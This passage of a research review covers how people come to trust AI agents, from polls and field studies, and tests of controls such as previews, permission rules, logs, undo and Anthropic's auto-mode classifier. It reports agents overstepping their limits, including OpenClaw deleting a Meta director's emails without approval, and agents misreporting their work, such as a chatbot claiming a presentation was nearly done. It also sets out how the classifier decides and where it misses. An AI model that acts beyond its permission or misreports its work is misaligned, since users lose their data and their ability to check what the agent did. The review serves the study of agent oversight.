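More polls ask about buying things than about any other task, and their results can vary widely with the wording. The highest figures come from a study by the marketing agency Croud, reported in MediaPost's *Study* (2026), and from PYMNTS's *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping*. PYMNTS's *Gen X Keeps the Wallet* (2026) gives a much lower figure for a single generation. A YouGov poll asked 1,000 Americans how likely they were to let AI buy for them, while the consultancy EY (2026) asked people what they had already done.

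| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conjointly, Australia | Would let an agent make a purchase without approval | 7% |
| EY | Have used an agent to buy something | 10% |
| Channel V Media, US | Would let an agent buy groceries | 11% |
| PYMNTS, Gen X | Want an agent to shop and buy for them | 23% |
| YouGov, US | Very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases | 42% |
| Croud, US | Open to AI purchasing on their behalf | 69% |
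| PYMNTS | Say yes to AI agents for shopping | 70% |

Much of the range probably depends on whether the agent needs the user's approval to act. Someone can be "open" to an agent that finds a pair of shoes and asks before buying them, and still refuse one that pays without asking. PYMNTS reports that interest rises sharply when people can preview, approve and undo what the agent does. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, describes results in which 74% of people trusted a personal agent more than their best friend, yet only about one in ten trusted agents to complete a transaction without approval.

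British polls show a similar contrast. In December 2025, YouGov found that 72% of UK adults would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. Less than a year later, another poll found that three quarters would let AI handle financial tasks, though few would let it move their savings or trade investments (Ingham, 2026). A person could give both answers if the financial task is sorting last month's spending into categories.

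People also disagree about what an agent is. SEON's finding that 68% of Americans use one every week is hard to reconcile with Channel V Media's 8%. It is even higher than the 49% of US adults who use AI chatbots at all, a Pew result reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). SEON also found that only 34% would let an agent see their calendar, so at least half of the weekly users would not. Many of them were probably thinking of ChatGPT or a voice assistant when they said they used an agent. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked an open question about AI, almost nobody mentioned agents. Wheeler and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by giving participants a definition.

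The share of people who say they would delegate at least one task depends partly on how many tasks the poll lists. Channel V Media reports that 40% of Americans would let an agent do at least one everyday task, but only 12% chose the most popular one, booking a restaurant. The total must therefore combine answers for at least four tasks, and a longer list could have raised it without anyone becoming more willing to delegate. Conjointly's American results imply that 60% would trust an agent with at least one of its ten tasks, which is 20 points higher on roughly the same measure, although the two polls of US adults were only a few months apart.

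Most of these polls also come from companies with something to sell. SEON, whose poll emphasizes fear of fraud, sells fraud protection. Channel V Media helps brands appear in AI answers, a service that companies will value more if they expect agents to choose products for shoppers. As Rijo says, this doesn't make the data wrong. But a sponsor can choose which result to put in the headline. Channel V Media's survey also found that only 18% of Americans think agents are a good idea. Putting that figure in the headline instead of 40% would have given quite a different impression.

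Survey answers about delegation describe hypothetical decisions, even when the questions are neutral and well worded. In a Channel V Media survey, five times as many people said they would delegate a task as said they used an agent. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude around the start of 2025, so the workers who most want automation aren't necessarily the ones who use AI most. Wheeler and colleagues asked people what they would pay for an automated version of each task. The median was $5 a month, about 30% of answers were zero, and one person said they would pay $200,000 for a one-off service.

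Polls may overstate how many people will start using an agent but understate how much freedom those users will give it. People who insist in a poll on checking everything may tire of it once the agent starts asking for approval, as the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users suggests.

### From where people start to how fast they change

A one-off survey measures people's attitudes before they have used an agent for long or at all. In terms of the Beta model, it gives a rough idea of a user's initial trust, but not of how much each success or failure will change that trust.

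SEON's survey came closest to asking how trust might change. When asked what would increase their trust in agents, 50% of people chose human support if something went wrong, 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes, and 23% said that nothing would. Those who said "nothing" may be the slowest to delegate, but people don't always predict well how they'll react to something they haven't tried. EY attributes the rapid adoption of AI less to growing trust than to familiarity from everyday, low-stakes use. If that is right, some people will gradually start delegating without ever deciding that they trust an agent more.

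YouGov's 8% and 52% don't show change over time either, because they describe different people in the same week. Repeated polls help a little. The share of Americans who told Pew that they interact with AI at least once a day fell from 41% in December 2022 to 34% in February 2024, then rose to 51% in February 2026. People are unlikely to have cut back on AI during the first year of ChatGPT, so the answers partly reflect what people count as AI. The later rise of 17 points could also have happened in very different ways. A sixth of the population might have gone from rare use to daily use within a week of trying a chatbot, or a much larger group might have moved gradually towards daily use over two years. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell which happened.

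## Individual users followed over time

Wheeler and colleagues recommend following users over time to find out whether they keep the same limits on an agent after it succeeds or fails. Few researchers have done so yet. The existing studies and personal accounts clearly show the order of events and the reasons people give. But they cover small groups, and sometimes one person, so they can't show how common each pattern is.

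The clearest record of individual change comes from *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 71 students in a spring 2025 programming course about GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The students answered before a lecture about Copilot, right after it, and after a 10-day project in which they all used Copilot to add the same feature to a large program.

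After the lecture, which included a short exercise with Copilot, 35 students said that their trust had risen. During the project, trust rose again for 17 of those 35 and fell for 14. Among all 71 students, the project raised trust for 28, lowered it for 26 and left it unchanged for 17.

The averages hid nearly all of these changes in individual users' trust. Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project.

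Of the students whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned Copilot's correct code as a reason, while 54% of those whose trust fell mentioned its incorrect code. Some students may have got better code than others, since Copilot doesn't give everyone the same answer, or they may have held it to different standards. Some students in both groups said that Copilot needed a competent programmer to finish the job, so the same observation could go with more trust or less. The surveys didn't record how often Copilot was right for each student, so it's impossible to tell the two explanations apart.

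### Trust in the answers and trust with data

People can come to trust AI more in one respect and less in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Participants rated AI's reliability and the safety of their data on scales from 1 to 8.

| Wave | Participants | Used AI daily | Reliability | Data safety |
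|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 52% | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 36 | 64% | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 23 | 96% | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Some people dropped out between waves and others joined, and the researchers compared group averages rather than each person's answers. The share of students rose from 43% to 61%, so the newcomers may explain part of the change. The researchers ran no significance tests. A rough calculation that treats the first and last waves as separate groups gives about a 5% probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in reliability, and about 10% for the one in data safety.

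The pattern is still plausible. People see whether an answer works but rarely see what happens to their data, so using AI more gives them little reason to feel safer about sharing it. Someone using an email agent might likewise trust its sorting more each week yet grow more reluctant to connect a second account.

Higher reliability ratings didn't mean that people could tell when AI was wrong. On the hardest of four maths problems, 47.8% of answers were correct, about 35 percentage points below the share that participants believed were correct. The researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem about this belief, so the two figures may cover slightly different groups.

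### Why people carry on after a failure

Beacock and colleagues argue that people don't need AI to perform reliably to keep using it, as long as they feel it makes them more able to shape their own lives. Between April and June 2025, 51 participants in New York, Berlin and Singapore each used video to record three experiences with AI. The researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and later spoke to 12 of them again.

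Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she credited it with much more important help, such as helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got investment advice based on an invented figure and noticed only after a long exchange. This didn't make him more cautious, and he said his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

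Beacock and colleagues found that people with unstable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from friends. She consulted a chatbot about grief, diet and conflicts at work, and felt that it had transformed her life. Isaac, who worked in the semiconductor industry, already felt in control of his life. He used AI often, but only to look things up, and it didn't make him feel more capable. Two equally trusting users might therefore delegate at different speeds because one has nobody else to ask.

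The researchers saw enthusiasm surge at the start, after which failures did little to reduce use. They present this as a challenge to Muir's view that trust grows in stages through repeated good performance. Participants seemed to weigh the benefits against the harm an error might do them. Teddy, a salesman, would accept a small chance of error if the likely damage was low, which is close to the expected-value rule for checking.

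These people mainly used chatbots, as Beacock and colleagues acknowledge, so their experience may not apply to agents. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. The failure Rhonda experienced was stressful, but she still had time to do the work herself. If an agent had sent the investors a bad presentation, she would not have had that chance.

The study also included only people who were daily users when it began, so it left out anyone who had already given up on AI after a bad failure. And people who keep using a tool don't necessarily stop checking it. Sal, for example, kept using the chatbot without trusting it at all. The study is good evidence that people keep using tools they know to be unreliable, but much weaker evidence of when they would let an agent act alone.

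Accounts of OpenClaw partly fill this gap, since it can act on its own. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 73,093 Reddit posts and comments in which people described their own experience of OpenClaw between January and April 2026. The labels covered what mattered to the writer, such as affordability or control, and whether the agent had supported it. The agent had supported what mattered to the writer in 67.7% of posts about how well tasks got done, 34.7% of those about the resources it used, and 10.7% of those about risk. The last figure is low partly because people seldom write about risk unless something worries them. Still, users were mostly satisfied with what the agent delivered and mostly dissatisfied with supervising it. This is consistent with people putting up with an agent's drawbacks for its results.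 But the analysis treats each post separately, so it can't show whether the people who complained later stopped using OpenClaw.

### Weeks and months with a personal agent

Trust did grow gradually in some other field studies. In *GROW* (2026), students used an AI coach to work on personal goals. They came to trust it as they returned and found that it still reflected what they had been working towards. Being clear about the coach's role and limits also helped. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics experts came to trust an AI system over time although they knew it was imperfect. Consistent behaviour may therefore build trust even when some results are wrong.

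People may also leave more decisions to an agent without changing any setting. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) reports a 14-day trial of PAIR, an AI companion for emotional support. Users' opening messages got 3.37% shorter each day and were about a third shorter by the end. Users had more probably learned how little they needed to tell PAIR than lost interest in it, since they started about as many sessions as before and rated its help slightly higher in the second week. Someone who gives an email agent shorter and shorter instructions likewise leaves more of the decisions to it.

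*Having Lunch Now* (2025) followed 12 graduate students for two weeks as they used an agent in the messaging app Slack that started conversations with them about their plans for the day. It concluded that seeing people gain or lose trust would require a longer trial.

The longest relationships in this research are with AI companions. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions and kept up the relationship for between three months and two years. Some of these companions could wake on a timer and send a message unprompted. The women had set this up themselves but still felt that the agent chose what to do once awake. They usually added enforced limits only after something had gone wrong. Nine of the ten described the agent as a romantic partner, so they probably had more reason than the owner of an email agent to repair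 the relationship instead of ending it.

### Letting an agent sort the inbox

Most published accounts of email agents come from enthusiasts who write about technology. The accounts are detailed, but enthusiasts are probably quicker than most people to try an agent and slower to give up on one.

In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes letting several agents watch his inbox and flag messages that needed his attention. At first he didn't trust them and kept checking the inbox himself. After a few months he was comfortable leaving it to them, mainly because they were good at separating important mail from noise. He then had an agent keep a constantly updated checklist of the emails he needed to answer, with deadlines.

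Siegler still turns down every reply the agents draft. He wants to know what goes out in his name and finds the drafts tedious to review, though he doesn't think they are bad. Better writing wouldn't remove his objection, as with the delegation regret that Pochampally and colleagues describe. He took a few months to hand over the sorting and may never hand over the writing, so no single figure describes how quickly he came to trust agents.

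Siegler has stopped checking, so he may learn of a missed email only if the sender writes again. He has some protection because three different agents each give him a morning summary. If only one of them mentions a message, he can see that the other two left it out.

The writer Cal Newport had a similar experience with Cora, an AI email service. In *Why Can't AI Empty My Inbox?*, he describes returning from a four-day trip to find only 24 new emails, all relevant. He was thrilled and slightly uneasy, and soon wanted the service to do more. But Cora could still have left out important emails.

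Some people who don't yet trust an agent start using it to find out whether they can. In the forum thread *Claude's New Mac Agent Handled My Entire Email Workflow*, another member asked the person testing the agent how they could be sure it wouldn't send an email by itself. The tester replied that they did not trust AI and were running a pilot because "trust must be earned". They added that employees had sometimes ignored their instructions too. While learning what the agent could do, the tester didn't let it answer email, which limited the harm its mistakes could cause.

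### From a test inbox to a real one

A pilot can also create too much trust. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, works on making AI systems do what people intend. For weeks she tried the agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it suggested which emails to archive or delete and acted only with her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes the agent as "gaining her trust on small tasks".

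In February 2026, Yue gave the agent access to her real inbox and told it to do the same there. It started deleting emails without asking her. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

Reports differ on how much mail the Meta AI director lost. Goldman (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete them.

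Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports Yue's own explanation. An AI model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to compress the session to continue, and it lost her instruction to wait when it did so. Yue called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had worked for weeks on the test inbox.

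Those weeks were good evidence that the agent made sensible suggestions and obeyed the rule while the rule was still in its context. But the test inbox was too small to show what the agent would do with an inbox it couldn't handle all at once. Another month of success would have raised Yue's trust further without making the real inbox any safer. The Beta model has the same problem because it counts every success equally. A full-size copy of her inbox would have been a better test.

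*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a user grants an agent access and the agent later uses it for activities the user never meant it to cover. Yue, by contrast, extended the access herself because the two jobs looked the same. Others could easily repeat her mistake, since few users would expect the size of an inbox to determine whether an agent asks before deleting mail.

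The rule was also only a written instruction to the model. Feng and colleagues examined the code of 12 open-source projects, including OpenClaw, and concluded that whether a limit holds depends on whether code or a prompt enforces it. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised, promised it wouldn't happen again, and saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than one given in conversation, but the agent can still fail to follow it, so the apology is a poor reason to trust the agent with the inbox again.

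### What people change after a failure

Many users keep delegating after an agent fails, but on different terms. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users. Each read short scenarios about five kinds of failure, such as an agent going beyond its task or reporting work it hadn't done. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it, how serious it was and how likely they would be to delegate again.

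People who had experienced a failure were 0.87 points more willing, on a five-point scale, to delegate again than people who thought the failure plausible but had not experienced it. They also rated it 0.60 points less serious. Mittal and colleagues connect this with research on risky choices, which finds that people give more weight to risks they have read about than to risks they have experienced. Another possible reason is that the sample consisted of frequent users, so it probably excluded people who had abandoned agents after a terrible failure.

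The most common long-term change was giving the agent clearer instructions, at 36% of the changes described by people who had experienced the failure. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its authority, and to check the work themselves if it had misreported what it did. One participant discarded all the agent's changes, redid the job, and began reviewing each change instead of relying on the agent's summary. This person called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A researcher who asked only about willingness to delegate would record a quick recovery and miss the extra checking.

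People also forget many failures. Before reading any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific case in which an agent had let them down in this way. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about agents that flatter or apologise too much said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Interviews and personal essays probably leave out many small failures for the same reason, and a daily diary would record more of them.

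Agent failures that happen to other people can also affect trust. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), and speakers discussed it on the main stage of a large technology conference in Barcelona. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that reading "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. If people give more weight to failures they have only read about, such a story may discourage a new user more than a similar mishap of their own would later.

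## Tests of controls for limiting, checking and overriding agents

People who keep delegating after an agent fails often tighten their control over it, for example by reviewing each change or taking away a permission. These controls may not catch the next mistake, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

An invented task helps to compare them. Nadia runs a print shop and tells her email agent to send Mr Cole the revised quote for £480. Her files also contain an older quote for £840, and she has two customers called Cole. The agent could attach the wrong quote, write to the wrong man, or do something she never asked for, such as offer a discount.

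The controls users get depend on the product. Claude's Gmail connection came with approval before each message, Gemini Agent lets people stop a task while they are online, ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps, and Comet did not ask once a task had started. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists several permission modes for Claude Code, including planning, manual approval, automated checks and bypassing the prompts. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 proposed systems for setting permissions for individual users, and found large gaps in usability, transparency and control.

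### Preview before sending

With a preview, the agent writes the email, shows Nadia the recipient, text and attachment, and waits for her answer. She can spot the discount, and probably the wrong Cole if she sees the full address. But if both quotes are called quote.pdf, she has to open the attachment to notice the wrong price.

After the OpenClaw experiment, 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 asked for stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues recommend showing outgoing mail in a draft window, but they did not test one. The best evidence on whether previews stop mistakes comes from the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. People caught more unsafe requests with a fuller prompt, but they took longer to decide and still approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

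Previews also slow the agent down, and it can't easily preview a step that depends on the result of an earlier one. Designers therefore have to choose which actions to preview. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research agent of the same name that sorts actions by whether they are always, sometimes or never irreversible. It asks the user before taking any action in the first group and carries out those in the last without asking. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask.

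Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action. In email, that could be a draft the user can edit. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show how easily the user could recover from the action, which would help people save their attention for emails they can't take back.

### Rules by type of action

Nadia could instead decide in advance what the agent may do, for example letting it search her files but making it ask before it sends anything. Yan compared such rules with two other controls in the simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. One group of users approved every action. For a second group, a language model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing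 information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when asked.

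People in the rules group approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this gap arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it. But the rules group still blocked the least when those automatic blocks are included. Some people may have felt that writing rules had already made them safe, though the experiment didn't test this. The difference between the rules group and the automated review group is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

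The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, along with only three that the task required. Blocking the unrequested actions still depended on the user reading the prompt and refusing, and participants approved 46% of them.

A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unrequested look at private data without stopping anything the task needed, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable to leave the decision open. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as letting the agent message familiar recipients but having it ask before messaging new ones. That would spare Nadia many prompts, but if she had written to both Coles before, the agent could email the wrong one without asking.

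The software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 tools into categories from their descriptions. Under a simulated "never" rule, it let through 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Pochampally and colleagues warn that users faced with too many options may choose settings that are far too loose or too strict.

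An agent can also obey every rule and do more than the user asked. If Nadia allows it to email customers, the discount breaks no rule. Stating the task's limits may help. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with 500 harmless tasks in which Claude Code took no unrequested actions when the prompt stated what the user had authorized. Without that statement, it took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs. Nadia could add "send this one email and change nothing else". But this is only a written instruction, and the agent could lose it, as Summer Yue's agent lost one when it compressed its session.

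### Approvals that stay in force

A single decision can also become a rule, because many agents save a user's "always allow" response and apply it to later actions. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) found that after 64 harmless tasks, saved approvals let two coding agents carry out, without asking, just over a tenth of the actions that would originally have needed approval. Users may not notice this change because the only sign of it is that a prompt no longer appears.

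*CreepScope* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent keeps a permission after the step that needed it. An agent that has just sent Nadia's quote may still have permission to send email while it reads her other mail. The paper proposes giving each step only the permissions it needs and withdrawing them when the step ends. This would limit the harm a later mistake could do, but if Nadia had to renew every permission herself, she would again face the prompts that saved approvals were meant to remove.

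### Plan review

For Nadia's task, a plan might be to find the latest quote, write a short message and send it to Mr Cole. She can add "check the price with me first" to it before the agent starts. But the plan doesn't show whether the agent will pick the £480 file or the £840 one.

*Magentic-UI* reports large gains from human involvement, but it used language models to simulate the humans. The researchers tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web searches, programming and reading files. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own. Its score rose to 51.9% when the simulated user had extra information about each task, including a plan written by a person, and to 42.6% when the simulated user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model.

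The simulated users could comment on the plan and answer the agent's questions. They also supplied the final answer when the agent failed to give one. The better-informed user supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, and if all those answers were right, they would account for most of the 21.6-percentage-point gain. The result therefore shows that a knowledgeable helper improves the outcome, but not how much reviewing plans contributed.

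In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants who edited plans got no more correct results on average than those who didn't, and their edits made some good plans worse. The 12 people who tried Magentic-UI mostly edited plans to add their own preferences, and many thought the agent followed the edited plans faithfully. They rated the system 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. While 75% found it easy to use, only 41.7% said they would like to use it frequently. The study had no comparison group without plan review.

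Plan review seems more useful for telling an agent what the user wants than for finding the agent's mistakes. Participants also wanted to change plans during a task, because they couldn't foresee every decision at the start, and they asked to see clearly what had changed. If Nadia's agent finds two Coles, it should ask her which one she means rather than stick to the plan she approved.

### Activity logs

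A log lets Nadia check afterwards which file the agent opened and where it sent the email. The log doesn't interrupt her, but she can't use it to spot the wrong quote until Mr Cole already has it.

The format of the log may affect what people notice. In the second of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people three kinds of summary of Magentic-UI's work. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with about six and a half for the others. Each kind of summary was tested on different questions, so some of the gap may be because some errors were easier to spot. When the researchers developed the list into a full display and tested it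 more rigorously, people worked faster but were not reliably more accurate.

A log can also be wrong. In the first study, one participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a food order, but the basket contained only two. Nadia's sent folder holds the actual message and attachment, so she would do better to check that than the agent's account.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest a running list of every file the agent touches, so that users can see side effects such as an unexpected new file. They warn that people may ignore a list that is too detailed. It may be better to put the agent's assumptions at the top. A user can read "I assumed you meant Daniel Cole" in a second and see the mistake directly, unlike with a list of 30 opened files.

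### Pause and takeover

Many browser agents let the user stop them, do part of the task and hand control back. If Nadia saw the agent open the wrong quote, she could pause it and attach the right one herself. Participants used Magentic-UI's takeover feature to get past slow or mistaken steps, and some wanted to enter passwords or other sensitive information themselves. Several also wanted to return to an earlier step, correct it and have the agent continue from there, so they wouldn't have to redo everything when they found a mistake late.

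Taking over from an agent depends on someone watching it, but eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave it running while they did something else. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay less. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to look at the right moment.

An agent could notify users when a task is taking unusually long. In automated tests on web tasks, the median failed run took 237 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for the median successful run, so a notice might bring users back to the tasks that most need them. The researchers did not test such a notice, and it would do little for a single email, which is sent almost instantly. The stop control also has to work wherever the user is, since Yue couldn't stop her agent from her phone.

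### Undo and delayed sending

Files are much easier to restore than emails. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of coding agents, compares systems that roll back a blocked command with one that blocks nothing. That system holds the agent's changes in a staging area and provides commands to inspect and reverse them. Nadia's equivalent is the outbox, where the agent's email waits for ten minutes and is then sent unless she cancels it.

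Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, so the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. A countdown is much less tiresome than a prompt because the user doesn't have to answer it, but it only helps if the user looks in time. If Nadia looked at one in five held emails and noticed 60% of the mistakes in those, the delay would stop 12% of all mistakes. Nobody in this research has tested how many bad emails a delay would stop.

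A longer delay might work better. The agent could prepare replies all day and hold them until Nadia reviews them together at five o'clock. People seem to like this kind of timing. In Oh and colleagues' study of week-long logs, participants accepted correct help that competed with their current work in only 26.7% of cases. They accepted help prepared while they were away in 97.8% of cases, even though it needed correcting the next morning. But at five o'clock Nadia is still approving emails in the ordinary way, with the same risk that she clicks through them. And a customer who needs the quote by noon can't wait until five.

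### How Anthropic's auto mode checks actions

Among automated checks, Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code has the most detailed published evaluation. According to Anthropic's engineers, auto mode doesn't check actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A classifier, which is itself a language model, decides whether to allow or block nearly everything else.

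The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. The engineers leave out the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

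Suppose Nadia uses a similar system for her email. The classifier would receive her request and the agent's attempt to send quote.pdf to one of the Coles. It might block the email if the agent had guessed which Cole she meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name, which auto mode should block. But the classifier doesn't have access to the price in the file, so it would probably let the £840 quote through. It checks for actions the user hasn't authorized, and attaching the wrong file is a mistake within an authorized action.

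When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users can list actions that the classifier must never allow. Auto mode suspends rules that permit almost any command, because they would let the agent bypass the classifier.

The second stage makes the system block fewer harmless actions but also miss more of the actions it should block. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the full system blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full system 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

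In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some code as consent to overwrite the code's history. Similarly, "sort out the Cole quote" could mean that an email agent should send the quote or only find it. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code and two rival products, and concluded that they work better with an explicit statement of what the user has authorized. A clear request may therefore keep the agent within the task and also give the checker something definite to compare the agent's actions with.

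### Auto mode compared with people

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode and the testers judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers' review would have added almost nothing to the automated check.

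The false alarm rate matters too, because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the published rates held, auto mode would block about 89 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones in every 100,000. Roughly one block in five or six would be correct, compared with fewer than one human refusal in 180 at the rates Hossain and colleagues found. A false alarm also usually makes the agent try again rather than interrupting the user. The comparison is rough because it combines tests of different versions on different actions.

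The 89% figure applies to commands designed to be obviously dangerous. The 83% catch rate on real cases of agents going too far is probably a better guide to less obvious problems, despite the small sample. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, as deleting rows from a live database would. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

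This is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Auto mode was still optional for customers, so those who used it may have had different skills or done different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 12 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flag 190 manual sessions and 500 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions involve serious harm, although the two modes are equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish how many sessions each mode had and how many it flagged.

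A language model also graded the harm and judged how clearly the user had asked for the action. It may have made mistakes, and these could differ between the modes if approved actions look more like requested ones. The grades also leave out actions that are harmless but unwelcome. An email that Nadia would have liked to see first might score zero for harm, yet students in the OpenClaw experiment objected to this kind of action.

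### A common default or personal settings

Anthropic made auto mode the default on only some Claude Code plans in August 2026, but a later version extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Users can still choose another mode. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's published test results cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well auto mode's check handles a tactless reply or a message to the wrong customer.

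One argument for a common default is that the settings most people write do little to protect them. In Yan's experiment, 16 of the 35 people with their own rules chose "ask" for all four categories. Many of the rules that Claude Code users write get rid of prompts by allowing nearly anything. People also pay less attention as prompts accumulate, so a default that works without their attention will protect many users better than one that depends on it.

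The argument for personal settings starts with how much people differ. Students in the website experiment by Dizon and colleagues, for example, differed in how they used the assistant. In Wu and colleagues' data-sharing survey, 46% of participants allowed a similar share of requests in every area of life the survey covered. If people's habits are this stable, an agent could learn them or ask about them once, while a single default for everyone will keep annoying the same users.

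Nearly all the students in the OpenClaw experiment wanted the final say over sending email, including those who generally liked to share control. Agents could therefore ask before sending by default, with an easy way for the few users who disagree to change this. Personal settings should matter more for filing, searching and scheduling, where the students' wishes differed widely.

Dizon and colleagues advise designers not to make delegation the default. They reason that if telling students to rely on the assistant couldn't produce uniform use, a default couldn't either. But they didn't test a default, which may change behaviour more than an instruction because it takes effect when people do nothing. Their evidence also covers only how often students messaged the assistant in one session, not what the students wanted.

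This advice conflicts with Anthropic's decision less than it seems to. Dizon and colleagues are concerned with whether people give work to the assistant at all, and want doing it by hand to be just as easy. Anthropic's default determines who checks the agent's actions once the user has given it a task. An email program could follow both by waiting until Nadia asks for help and then checking the agent's actions automatically.

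Both sides favor building safeguards into the agent's actions over relying on users to hold back. Dizon and colleagues recommend this because students in the website experiment didn't use the assistant less for deletions. Their safeguards would include previews, confirmation steps and reversible operations, whereas auto mode removes most confirmations. Neither side has measured whether users of an email agent would be happier, or make fewer serious mistakes, under its preferred design.

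### Predicting what a user would allow

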